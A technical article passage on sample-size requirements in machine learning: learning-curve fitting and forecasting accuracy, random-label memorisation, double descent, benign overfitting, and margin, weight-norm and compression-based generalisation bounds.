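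Gains slowed after 150 images per class, and the researchers saw no substantial improvement after 500. They recommended 150 to 500 images per class for projects with limited resources. Their headline accuracy of 94%, an average over all the sample sizes, overstates the results. The researchers calculated it by scoring each class against the other seven, so a program that always answers "not a kangaroo" would get 87.5% on kangaroos. On average, the networks recognised 72% of the images in each class.

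It is also unclear where the largest training sets, with 1,000 images per class, came from. Shahinfar and colleagues describe selecting 750 images per class and reserving 250 for testing, which leaves 500 for training. If the largest sets contained repeated images, the lack of improvement after 500 would be unsurprising.

### Why one example can be worth more than another

Similar classes need more examples than distinct ones. The ImageNet challenge included 120 breeds of dog, while an older benchmark had a single class for dogs. A thousand photographs per class satisfies Warden's rule in both cases, but breeds differ from each other in much smaller details than dogs differ from other classes.

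Overlap between classes can also set a limit that no number of examples will remove. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, describe two exact results for the nearest-neighbour classifier. If two equally common classes lie far apart, it makes mistakes only when all n training examples come from the same class, and its average error is 2⁻ⁿ. Ten examples bring it to 0.1%. In the other case, inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x belongs to the first class with probability x. The average error is then

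1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

Ten examples bring this to 34.4%, and it can never go below 33.3%. Even a classifier that used the true probabilities would be wrong 25% of the time.

The number of examples a class needs also depends on how varied the class is. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner that has to see each of K patterns in the data. If the patterns are equally common, the error after n examples falls as e^(−n/K). With 1,000 patterns, about 5% of the error remains after 3,000 examples and 0.7% after 5,000. If a few patterns are common and most are rare, the error falls much more slowly, as a power of n. Extra photographs of trucks then mostly show kinds the model has already seen, while many of its mistakes are on kinds it hasn't.

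Wrong labels make the difference between classes harder to measure. If a share r of the labels in a two-class problem flip at random, the difference in average label between two groups of examples shrinks to 1 − 2r times its original size. Measuring it with the same relative precision then takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples, which is 1.6 times as many for 10% wrong labels and 2.8 times for 20%. Wrong test labels also limit what an experiment can measure. ImageNet's creators checked 1,500 test images and found five labelling errors, or 0.3%. At that error rate, the test could not reliably distinguish a classifier with 0.1% error from one with 0.3%.

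Counts per class usually come from balanced datasets, but wildlife cameras take thousands of pictures of common animals and very few of rare ones. Shahinfar and colleagues put the rare species into their mixed class, which a person then has to sort. Jain and Raudys found that unequal class sizes also raise the error of Fisher's discriminant, especially when there are many features.

Near-duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is. The Australian cameras took ten pictures each time something triggered them, so 1,000 consecutive pictures could show as few as 100 events. If a random split puts pictures from one burst into both the training and the test set, the measured error will be too low. Shahinfar and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing pictures at even intervals over the recording period. They still trained and tested on the same camera sites, and warned against relying on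 the results elsewhere.

### Fitting a learning curve

Because so much depends on the task, practitioners can use the examples they already have to estimate how many more they need. A learning curve gives test error as a function of the number of training examples. To draw one, they train the same model on subsets of increasing size and measure its error on a fixed test set. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), a study of motion-sensor data, used ten sizes and averaged over several random subsets at each. The usual next step is to fit a formula such as

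error = a + b n^(−c)

where n is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, b sets the scale and c sets the speed of improvement.

Suppose a classifier has test errors of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.17 after training on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. The first doubling lowers the error by 0.08 and the second by 0.05. Under the formula, each drop is a fixed multiple of the one before, here 0.05/0.08 = 0.625, which makes c about 0.68. All future drops add up to 0.05 × (0.625 + 0.625² + …), or about 0.083, so the error levels off at a = 0.087. Reaching an error of 0.10 means shrinking the part above this floor from 0.083 to 0.013, which takes 3.9 more doublings, or about 30,000 examples in total.

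A change of one percentage point in the last measurement changes the answer completely.

| Error at 2,000 examples | Speed c | Floor a | Examples for an error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.02 | About 5,300 |
| 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.087 | About 30,000 |
| 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.14 | No number is enough |

Such a change can easily happen by chance. On a test set of 1,000 examples, an error rate of 17% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The fit in the first row has a negative floor, which is impossible for an error rate. Setting the floor to zero and fitting the three points as closely as possible gives about 5,700 examples, but three measurements are too few to tell which curve is right. The formula has three parameters, so it passes exactly through any three points of this kind, and an exact fit is not evidence that the curve is right.

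More measurements and larger test sets both help, but in a small project they take examples that are also needed for training. According to 37steps, anyone with enough spare examples for a good test would usually get a better classifier by training on them.

The choice of formula also matters. Shahinfar and colleagues fitted the recognition rate as 0.32 + 0.09 ln n, where n is the number of images per class. This formula passes 100% at about 1,900 images per class. *Estimating required sample size for model training* (Verster, 2021), a tutorial on classifying flowers with a pretrained network, fitted accuracy as 0.645 × n^0.048, where n is the total number of images. The curve predicted 95.2% for the full 3,303 images, and the network reached about 96%, but the same curve passes 100% at about 9,200 images. The tutorial also drew its pilot samples with replacement, so the largest, of 1,651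 draws, would contain only about 1,300 different images.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Cho and colleagues assumed that accuracy would eventually reach 100%, which means an error floor of zero, and gave most weight to their two largest samples. Their curve predicted 98% accuracy at 1,000 images per class, and the measured figure was 97.25%. They then forecast that 99.5% would take 4,092 images per class. The 0.75-point miss matters for this second forecast, because a curve of the same form drawn through the measured results at 200 and 1,000 images per class reaches 99.5% only at about 420,000.

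The same thing happens with much larger datasets. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues estimated how many ImageNet photographs a network needs to reach 67% accuracy. It needed about 900,000, or 900 per class. They fitted four formulas to results from training on up to 600,000 photographs. The accuracy forecasts were wrong by only 1 to 6%, but the estimates of the data needed were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000 photographs. Learning curves are nearly flat at this stage, so a small error in forecast accuracy produces a large error in the estimated number of photographs.

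The power law's predictions were worse when they started from a tenth of the dataset, missing later accuracies by about 24 percentage points on average. It overestimated how fast the network would improve and so underestimated how many photographs were needed. A formula based on the arctangent missed by only three points on average, but it could give an estimate of 4.5 million photographs when 900,000 were enough.

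Mahmood and colleagues suggest collecting data in several rounds and refitting the curve after each. They also aim for slightly higher accuracy than they need, and choose the extra margin based on experience with an earlier dataset, here CIFAR-10. The table shows the power law's results on ImageNet, at the target accuracy where relying on it gave the smallest share of the data needed.

| Rounds of collection | Share of the required data collected | With the extra margin |
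|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 116% |
| 3 | 77% | 110% |
| 5 | 85% | 107% |

The margin can cause a large overestimate when there is only one round. In a task that involved mapping a car's surroundings, the power law with the margin gave an estimate more than 24 times the data required. Over five rounds, the excess fell to about 7% at the most favourable target.

Forecasts from very small pilots are weaker still. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) used pilots of 30 people to predict how well a model of gene activity would rank patients in a full study. Across 64 tasks, an ordinary curve fit missed the final rank correlation by 0.260 on average. Assuming that the full study would match the pilot gave an average error of 0.274, so fitting a curve hardly helped. A method that had learned typical curve shapes from earlier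 studies reduced the error to 0.180.

Information from outside the pilot seems to help in other settings too. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of extrapolation varies and improves when researchers add similar data from elsewhere. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for pretrained networks on chest X-rays, where the slope of the curve at 50 examples correlated strongly with its final level. This could help a hospital decide which diseases are worth labelling more images for, but a strong correlation across diseases doesn't mean that the forecast for any one of them is precise enough to set a sample size.

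### Curves with other shapes

Viering and Loog found that a power law with a floor often fits well, but that no formula fits every case. In one study they review, decision trees were trained on 121 datasets. A standard type of formula fitted the learning curve well for 86 of them. Among those 86, an exponential fitted best for 64 and the power law for 13.

The speed of improvement also varies widely. For large neural networks, Viering and Loog cite values of c between 0.07 and 0.35, depending mainly on whether the task involves images, speech or text. If the floor is zero, halving the error takes about seven times as much data at c = 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at c = 0.07. With very small samples, the error may not follow a power law, because the network does little better than guessing.

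All of these formulas assume that error falls steadily and by less with each added example. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, checked how often that is true. They trained 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets, starting with 16 examples and adding about 9% more at a time, with 25 random splits of each dataset. They counted a curve as ill-behaved only if a strict statistical test showed that error rose with more data or began to fall faster after slowing down. About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, almost twice the earlier estimates.

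| Learning method | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid type | 58.1% |

Rescaling the features rarely solved the problem, and the standard formulas fitted these curves significantly worse. The datasets were tabular, so the percentages may not apply to images.

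The older ratios help explain the result for linear discriminants. In the approximation above, T becomes infinite when the total number of examples, 2N, equals the number of features. Viering and Loog describe a version of Fisher's discriminant that also works with fewer examples than features. Its error often falls at first, rises to a peak where the two numbers are about equal, and then falls again. Someone who ran a pilot just before the peak could conclude that more data makes the classifier worse. A training set with ten examples per class for each feature is well past the peak.

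Learning curves for different methods can also cross. In another study that Viering and Loog review, the curves for logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples and trees better on large ones. The method that performs better in a pilot can therefore perform worse on the full dataset.

Viering and Loog also constructed a case in which early results are almost useless for predicting later error. Each example has 100 features. The first 99 are random noise, and the last is +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. With fewer than 100 examples, small weights on the noise are enough to fit the labels, and their linear classifier is fitted to keep weights small. At 100 examples, only one set of weights fits, with all the weight on the last feature, and the error drops to zero. A learning curve fitted to the first 80 examples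 would not predict this drop.

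## Networks with more weights than training examples

The peaks at the end of the previous section occur where a model has about as many parameters as training examples. Many image classifiers have far more parameters than training examples. The table below compares five networks trained on the ImageNet challenge's 1,281,167 images.

| Network | Weights | Weights per training image | Images required at ten per weight |
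|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.2 million | 1 | 12 million |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 20 | 256 million |
| AlexNet | 60 million | 47 | 600 million |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 108 | 1.4 billion |
| ResNet-152x4 | About 930 million | About 730 | 9.3 billion |

SqueezeNet was designed to be small and matches AlexNet's accuracy with about a fiftieth of the weights. ResNet-152x4 has 152 layers, each four times the usual width. Even SqueezeNet is trained on only a tenth of the images that the rule of ten examples per weight requires, and ResNet-152x4 is trained on about 1/7,300.

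### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks with more weights than training examples can memorise their training data. They gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random class and trained four networks on these labels. They used the same images, networks and training settings as for the true labels. The runs in the table used no cropped copies of the images and no penalty on large weights.

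| Network | Weights per image | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced Inception | 33 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Reduced AlexNet | 28 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 35 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 24 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

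Random labels don't help a network classify new images, so the test error is about 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. But the networks still fitted almost all of the random training labels, and training took only slightly longer than on the true ones. The Inception network also fitted labels attached to pure noise instead of photographs. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, Inception's training error stayed at zero, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

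The result was similar on ImageNet. Inception V3, which has about 24 million weights, or 19 per training image, learned 95.2% of the random labels on more than a million images. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network classified 99.5% of the training images and 59.8% of the test images correctly.

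Regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage overfitting, does not explain the difference. Cropped copies, a penalty on large weights and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, together raised Inception V3's test accuracy on the true labels from 59.8% to 77.8%. The network still learned 91.2% of the random labels when trained with the penalty and dropout. On CIFAR-10, the penalty stopped the reduced AlexNet from fitting random labels, but the other three networks still fitted more than 99% of them.

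A network can memorise a dataset with fewer than 30 weights per example. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. The proof combines each example's inputs into a single number, chosen so that no two examples share a value, and sorts the examples by that number. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below one example and outputs zero for all the earlier ones. The output for the first example then depends only on the first unit, the output for the second on the first two units, and so on. We can therefore set the output weights one at a time, giving each example its label without changing the outputs for earlier examples. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs each, this takes 103,072 weights, or about two per image.

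### The argument against counting

The experiment supports a short argument about the reduced Inception network:

1. The runs on true and random labels have the same architecture, number of weights, VC dimension, number of images and number of classes.
2. A formula that uses only these quantities gives the same answer for both runs.
3. The generalisation gap is 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other.
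4. Therefore, no such formula can predict the gap correctly in both runs.

The conclusion applies to every rule based on the ratio of examples to weights, VC dimension or classes. A formula that also uses other quantities could still work if those quantities differ between the runs, as the magnitude of the trained weights may.

An upper limit on the gap can be correct for both runs only if it is at least 90 points, which is too high to be useful for the run on true labels. VC bounds have this problem because they hold for every labelling of the inputs, including a random one. Bounds that use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model class can fit random two-way labels on the actual training inputs, have the same problem. The maximum Rademacher complexity is 1, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be about 1 for these networks.

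The network with three hidden layers has 1,735,178 weights, only 5% more than the reduced Inception. When trained on the true labels, both fit all 50,000 of them, but the gap is 48 points for the first network and 14 for Inception. Inception applies the same small filters across the whole image, while the other network gives every pixel value its own weights, a difference that the number of weights doesn't reflect.

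### Sufficient and necessary conditions

The rules can be defended as sufficient conditions. If a network has ten examples per weight and fits them well, its test error should be close to its training error. The rules don't cover a network with 0.03 examples per weight, so that network's success doesn't contradict them. A counterexample would need many examples per weight, a low training error and a high test error, and the random-label experiment doesn't provide one. With ten randomly labeled examples per weight, a network could probably do little better than guess on its own training set, so both errors would be near 90% and the gap between them would be small.

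Under this reply, the theorems of Vapnik and of Baum and Haussler still hold, since the experiment never contradicted them. The ratios also remain useful in one way, because a researcher with enough examples per weight has some reason to trust a low training error.

A low ratio of training examples to weights doesn't justify rejecting a dataset, because the supposed minimum isn't a necessary condition. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-layer network with 1,558,026 weights that can exceed Widrow's target of 90% correct on CIFAR-10 when its training includes cropped and flipped copies of the images. That is 0.03 original images per weight, about 1/300 of the supposed minimum.

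The gap between training and test error can also be small when the ratio of training examples to weights is low. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel model, which compares each new input with all the training examples, to the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The model had one coefficient per training example for each of the ten digits. It fitted the training labels exactly, and its test error was 1.2%.

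Devroye and Lugosi's lower bounds give a necessary condition only for the worst distribution, and photographs with their true labels are evidently much easier to learn.

### Double descent

Adding weights to a network that already fits its training data can lower its test error. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and named the overall pattern double descent. As the model grows, test error first falls and then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero. Beyond the threshold, test error falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

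In one experiment, researchers trained models on 10,000 MNIST digits. Each model was a weighted sum of random wave-shaped functions of the pixels, and training adjusted only the weights. Test error peaked at 10,000 functions, one per example, where the model was no better than guessing. With more functions, the error fell below the best result for any model with fewer than 10,000. The error was lowest for a kernel model equivalent to using infinitely many functions.

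The threshold can be higher than one weight per example. Belkin and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits and found the threshold at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. These networks have ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and were trained to match ten numbers for every example, or 40,000 in total.

By the same reasoning, the researchers estimated that fitting ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might take a billion weights. They suggested that most ImageNet networks might therefore have too few weights to reach the peak. This is hard to reconcile with Inception V3, which fitted 99.5% of the labels with about 24 million weights. A likely reason is that a correct classification only requires the right class to have the highest output, not that the other 999 outputs match exact values.

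Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found double descent in modern image and translation networks. In their main example, they trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. They explained the position of the peak in test error using effective model complexity, their term for the largest number of examples on which a training procedure gets close to zero training error. The peak occurs where this number roughly equals the size of the training set.

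Effective model complexity depends on the labels and the training procedure as well as the network. Wrong labels and cropped copies make the training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak in test error to larger networks. Longer training raises the complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak as it trains, with its test error falling, rising and then falling again. Because the peak shifts with the labels and the training procedure, neither the number of weights nor the VC dimension determines where it occurs.

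Double descent was strongest when some labels were wrong. With correct labels, the ResNets' test error levelled off near the threshold on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100. Stopping each run at its lowest test error usually removed the peak, but not for one set of ResNets on CIFAR-100.

More training data can also raise the error. A larger dataset takes a larger network to fit, so a network that was past the peak can end up at the peak when data is added. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to translate German into English. At some sizes, networks trained to completion on 18,000 examples did worse than networks of the same size trained on 4,000. For five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, using four times as many images brought no improvement over a range of network sizes. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, they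 saw no case in which more data raised the error.

### Ten examples per parameter and ten parameters per example

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of p features plus random noise with variance σ². The features are independent and have variance 1, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to r², the strength of the signal. We fit the coefficients to n examples by least squares.

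If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the examples exactly, and we choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps, ends at this solution if all of them start at zero. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess error, meaning the average squared error beyond the unavoidable σ², when n and p are both large:

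σ² × p/(n − p) if p < n

r² × (1 − n/p) + σ² × n/(p − n) if p > n

The table shows the results for n = 100.

| Features | Examples per parameter | Excess error from noise | Excess error from lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.11σ² | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 9σ² | 0 |
| 110 | 0.91 | 10σ² | 0.09r² |
| 200 | 0.5 | σ² | 0.5r² |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.11σ² | 0.9r² |

The error from noise is the same with ten examples per parameter as with ten parameters per example. With 90 features, the data barely determine some combinations of the coefficients, so a little noise can make those coefficients very large. With 100 features, only one set of coefficients fits exactly, and it reproduces all the noise. With 1,000 features, many sets fit exactly, and the smallest one spreads the noise over many small coefficients that have little effect on a new example.

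On average, the fit captures only a tenth of the signal, because 100 examples vary in only 100 of the 1,000 possible directions and the fitted coefficients are zero in all the others. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of r², and the model with 1,000 features has a lower error only if r² is more than about 1.1σ².

These are large-sample values. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives an exact formula for normally distributed features. At 90 features it gives 10σ² instead of 9σ², and from 99 to 101 features the expected error is infinite.

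The table also assumes that the model always includes every feature that matters, so the problem changes along with the model. Belkin, Hsu and Xu instead fixed the problem at 100 features and varied how many the model used, with 40 examples, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. If the model picks its features at random, their formula gives a total error of 1.04 with no features, 3.2 with 30 and 0.67 with all 100. Using all 100 features gives a lower error than using any number of randomly chosen features up to 40.

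They also considered a model that adds the most useful features first, where the squared coefficient of the jth feature is proportional to 1/j². By the same formula, the error is lowest, at 0.12, with 14 features. Including every feature therefore works well when the useful ones are numerous, weak and hard to identify, but someone who knows which ones matter can do much better with a small model.

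We can also hold the number of features fixed and add examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, used 1,000 features with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.01. The excess error is 0.19 with 900 examples, rises to 1.00 with 990, and doesn't fall back to 0.19 until there are about 1,053. When the number of examples is close to the number of features, a new example is almost a combination of the earlier ones. The fit has to match the noise in that example's output using only the small part that is new, which takes large coefficients.

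### When overfitting does little harm

Features in real data rarely have equal variance. Images, for example, vary a lot in overall brightness but little in most fine details. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) worked out when a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, which they called benign overfitting.

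Their conditions concern the variances of the data along independent directions, sorted from largest to smallest. The first k directions count as strong. This k is the smallest number for which the total variance of the remaining directions, divided by the largest variance among them, is at least a constant multiple of n. As the number of examples n grows, overfitting is benign if

- the total variance of all directions, divided by the largest variance, becomes small compared with n;
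- the number of strong directions, k, becomes small compared with n;
- the effective number of weak directions becomes large compared with n. This number is the square of their summed variances divided by the sum of their squared variances, and it equals the plain count when the variances are equal.

The first condition keeps the model from losing the signal, and the other two limit the error caused by noise. In the earlier example with 1,000 equal features and 100 examples, there are no strong directions and 1,000 weak ones, so noise adds little error. But the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction is 1,000, ten times the number of examples, so the model loses most of the signal.

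Suppose instead that five features have variance 1 and contain all the signal, while 10,000 others have variance 0.001 and are irrelevant. The total variance is 15 times the largest. With 100 examples, there are five strong directions and effectively 10,000 weak ones. A model fitted to all the features has an excess error of approximately 0.05σ² + 0.01r², compared with 0.053σ² for least squares on the five useful features alone. The large model has 100 parameters per example and reproduces all the noise in its training data, but it is almost as accurate as the model with only the useful features.

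The weak features make this possible because together they vary enough to match the noise in each training example, but their contributions mostly cancel on a new example. They also shrink the five important coefficients by about 9%, which accounts for the small loss of signal.

Hastie and colleagues found a related result for data in which many features are noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities. The error can keep falling as features are added, because each one provides more information about those quantities. Large neural networks behave similarly, but the mathematical link is limited to cases where training barely changes the weights from their random starting values. Most networks also learn their own features, while these theories take the features as given.

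### Whether the peak survives tuning

The regression results above use no regularisation. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the squared error on the training data. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that with the best λ, more data never raises the expected error when the features are independent, normally distributed and of equal variance. The best λ is pσ²/r² for any number of examples, which is 10 for the problem with 1,000 features. The table applies their formula, using a large-sample approximation.

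| Examples | Excess error without a penalty | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty removes the peak but makes almost no difference far from it. It can't recover signal in directions that the examples don't cover, so the error at 100 examples is still 0.90.

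The same paper proves that larger models are never worse in a similar setting, and reports experiments in which tuned penalties also reduced or removed the peak in image networks. The proofs depend on equal variances. The paper also constructs a case, with unusual inputs and noise that varies from input to input, in which more data raises the error even with the best penalty. Nobody knows the best λ in advance, but Hastie and colleagues showed that choosing it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out examples, works as well as knowing it when samples are large. They also found that the best penalty can shrink to zero when the signal lies along the strongest directions and there are far more features than examples.

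### Whether the peak survives a better count

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that some of the evidence for double descent comes from plotting two different kinds of parameter on one axis. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues had also reported double descent in decision trees. They first increased the number of leaves, or end points, in a single tree. Once the tree was as large as possible, they averaged more and more full-sized trees. The second descent began exactly where they switched to averaging. When Curth and colleagues switched earlier, the peak moved or disappeared. They found the same in boosting.

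In their analysis of linear regression with n training examples, each new feature up to the nth adds a coefficient for the data to determine. Beyond n features, the exact fit with the smallest coefficient norm is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, chosen without using the outputs. Further features improve those combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

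Curth and colleagues then counted the effective parameters of trees, boosting and linear regression, which all predict with a weighted sum of the training outputs. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. For example, a method that averages the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so it has n/k effective parameters. When they plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, the double descent curves became traditional U-shaped curves.

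In the regression example with 100 training examples, the effective number of parameters is 100 times the error from noise, divided by σ². This is about 11 for the model with 10 features, 900 for the one with 90, and 11 for the one with 1,000. The largest model therefore has about nine examples per effective parameter, close to the ratio in the old rule.

This helps explain why noise doesn't overwhelm the largest model, but it doesn't make the rule usable for planning. Calculating the effective number requires a fitting method and the inputs, and for some models the outputs too. In linear regression it doesn't depend on the outputs, so it is the same for true and random labels, and the argument from the random-label experiment applies to it as well. It also doesn't account for the signal that the 1,000-feature model loses. Curth and colleagues left open whether their explanation extends to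 deep networks.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that double descent is neither new nor specific to neural networks. It shows the pattern in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and traces it back to some three decades before Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named it. It also argues that larger models past the peak in test error can be easier to compress, which you could not tell from the number of weights.

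*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical importance of double descent. The paper notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because common training methods such as early stopping prevent it. This fits the effective model complexity explanation, since a network must get close to zero training error to reach the peak. The paper still credits double descent with prompting researchers to reconsider how deep learning works.

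*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (October 2026) suggests that large networks can memorise wrong labels without much harm from training too long. It trained image networks on 6,144 images, some with random labels, using about 1.16 and 447 weights per image. In the reported conditions with random labels, the networks memorised those labels completely, but their test error levelled off close to its lowest value. Amari and colleagues had found that early stopping helped considerably when there were fewer than 30 examples per weight, and all of these networks had less than one.

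## Measures of complexity that do not count weights

A minimum ratio of training examples to complexity would work only if the measure of complexity differed between a network trained on true labels and the same network trained on random ones. The main candidates are the margin between classes, the magnitude of the weights, and the number of bits needed to describe the trained model.

### Margins

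The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose all the examples lie within a distance R of some point, and we allow only boundaries that stay at least Δ away from every example. Vapnik describes a theorem showing that the VC dimension of these classifiers is at most (R/Δ)² + 1, or one more than the number of input features if that is smaller. If the margin is wide enough, this bound does not depend on the number of weights.

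The reason is easiest to see for boundaries that pass through the central point. Suppose classifiers with margin Δ can shatter k points. We treat each point as an arrow from the centre, reverse the arrows of the points labelled negative, and join them end to end. Each arrow advances at least Δ in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so the chain ends at least kΔ from where it starts, whatever the labels. But if we choose the labels by coin flips, the arrows partly cancel, and the average squared distance from start to end is at most kR². Therefore k²Δ² is at most kR², which means k is at most (R/Δ)².

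A linear classifier with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image has a VC dimension of 3,073. If it separates its training images with a margin of one tenth of R, its VC dimension falls to at most 101, so the rule of ten examples per unit of VC dimension requires at most 1,010 images instead of 30,730.

Proved bounds require far more examples. Herbrich, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, in *Sparsity vs. Large Margins for Linear Classifiers*, quote a classical margin bound that multiplies (R/Δ)² by 64 and by two logarithms. In our example, this bound is vacuous with fewer than about 4.9 million images. They calculated that even with the widest possible margin, equal to R, the bound requires 153,892 examples to limit the test error to 29%.

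Their own bound reaches 29% with only 100 examples at that margin. It applies to classifiers whose boundary depends on a few of the training examples, here 25, and treats the other 75 as a kind of test set. If a quarter of the images determine the boundary in our example, about 7,400 images are enough to limit the error to 10% with 95% confidence, though this limit covers only new inputs outside the margin. The bound also weakens quickly when the classes are less distinct. In one of the researchers' simulations with 100 examples, the measured error was 7%, but the bound was vacuous.

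### The size of the weights

In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), Peter Bartlett extended the idea of a margin to neural networks. These networks usually output a number whose sign gives the class, and training pushes that number away from zero. Bartlett counted a training example as correct only if the output had the right sign and was at least γ from zero.

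The version of the VC dimension for this stricter standard is called the fat-shattering dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points for which the class can produce every labelling with outputs at least γ above or below a reference value fixed for each point. A network with small weights can't change its output much between similar inputs, so it may shatter a large set only with some outputs less than γ from their reference values, which doesn't count.

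Bartlett's theorem limits test error to the share of training examples that aren't classified correctly with a margin of at least γ, plus a term that depends on the fat-shattering dimension. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid units, that dimension is at most of the order of A²n/γ², ignoring logarithms, where A is a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights into the output unit. This bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, so the network could have any number of weights.

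Bartlett saw this as a plausible explanation of why some networks succeed with fewer examples than weights. It also supports early stopping and penalties on large weights, since both keep the weights small.

The bound is very sensitive to A, though. When the same limit applies to every unit, the number of examples required grows roughly as A⁶ for two layers of weights and A¹² for three, so doubling A multiplies it by 64 or 4,096. The constants are also large enough that, with a fat-shattering dimension of 1,000, the theorem gives no useful guarantee below about 680,000 examples.

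Two decades later, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) found in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that newer bounds based on the size of the weights were also vacuous for networks trained in the usual way.

The weights can also change size without changing the function the network computes. In a network of rectified linear units, we can double all the weights into a hidden unit and halve all the weights out of it, and the network's output stays the same.

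### Examples per bit

A description of the trained model leads to a bound with a much simpler proof. For a finite class of functions, the usual argument divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among them. We can instead divide it unequally. Before seeing the data, we give each function h a probability P(h), with a total of at most 1, and allow it a share P(h)δ of the failure probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a particular function's test error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2t²n) for n examples. Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives

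test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every function at once. If all K functions have the same probability, ln(1/P(h)) is ln K, and this is the textbook bound for a finite class, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. Otherwise, a function with a high P(h) has a tighter bound, however many other functions the class contains.

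Compressed file sizes are a convenient source of probabilities. We choose a compression method in advance and give a model that compresses to b bits a probability of 2^(−b). These probabilities add up to at most 1 as long as no compressed file is the beginning of another. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b, so the bound depends on the number of training examples per bit of the compressed model.

| Gap between training and test error | Examples per bit | Largest file for 50,000 examples |
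|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 1.4 | 4.5 kilobytes |
| 10 percentage points | 35 | 180 bytes |
| 1 percentage point | 3,500 | 2 bytes |

These figures ignore the confidence term, which is small except at a one-point gap, where it reduces the allowance to about one byte. The reduced Inception network from the random-label experiment takes up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. To guarantee a gap of at most ten points on CIFAR-10, we would have to compress it by a factor of about 37,000.

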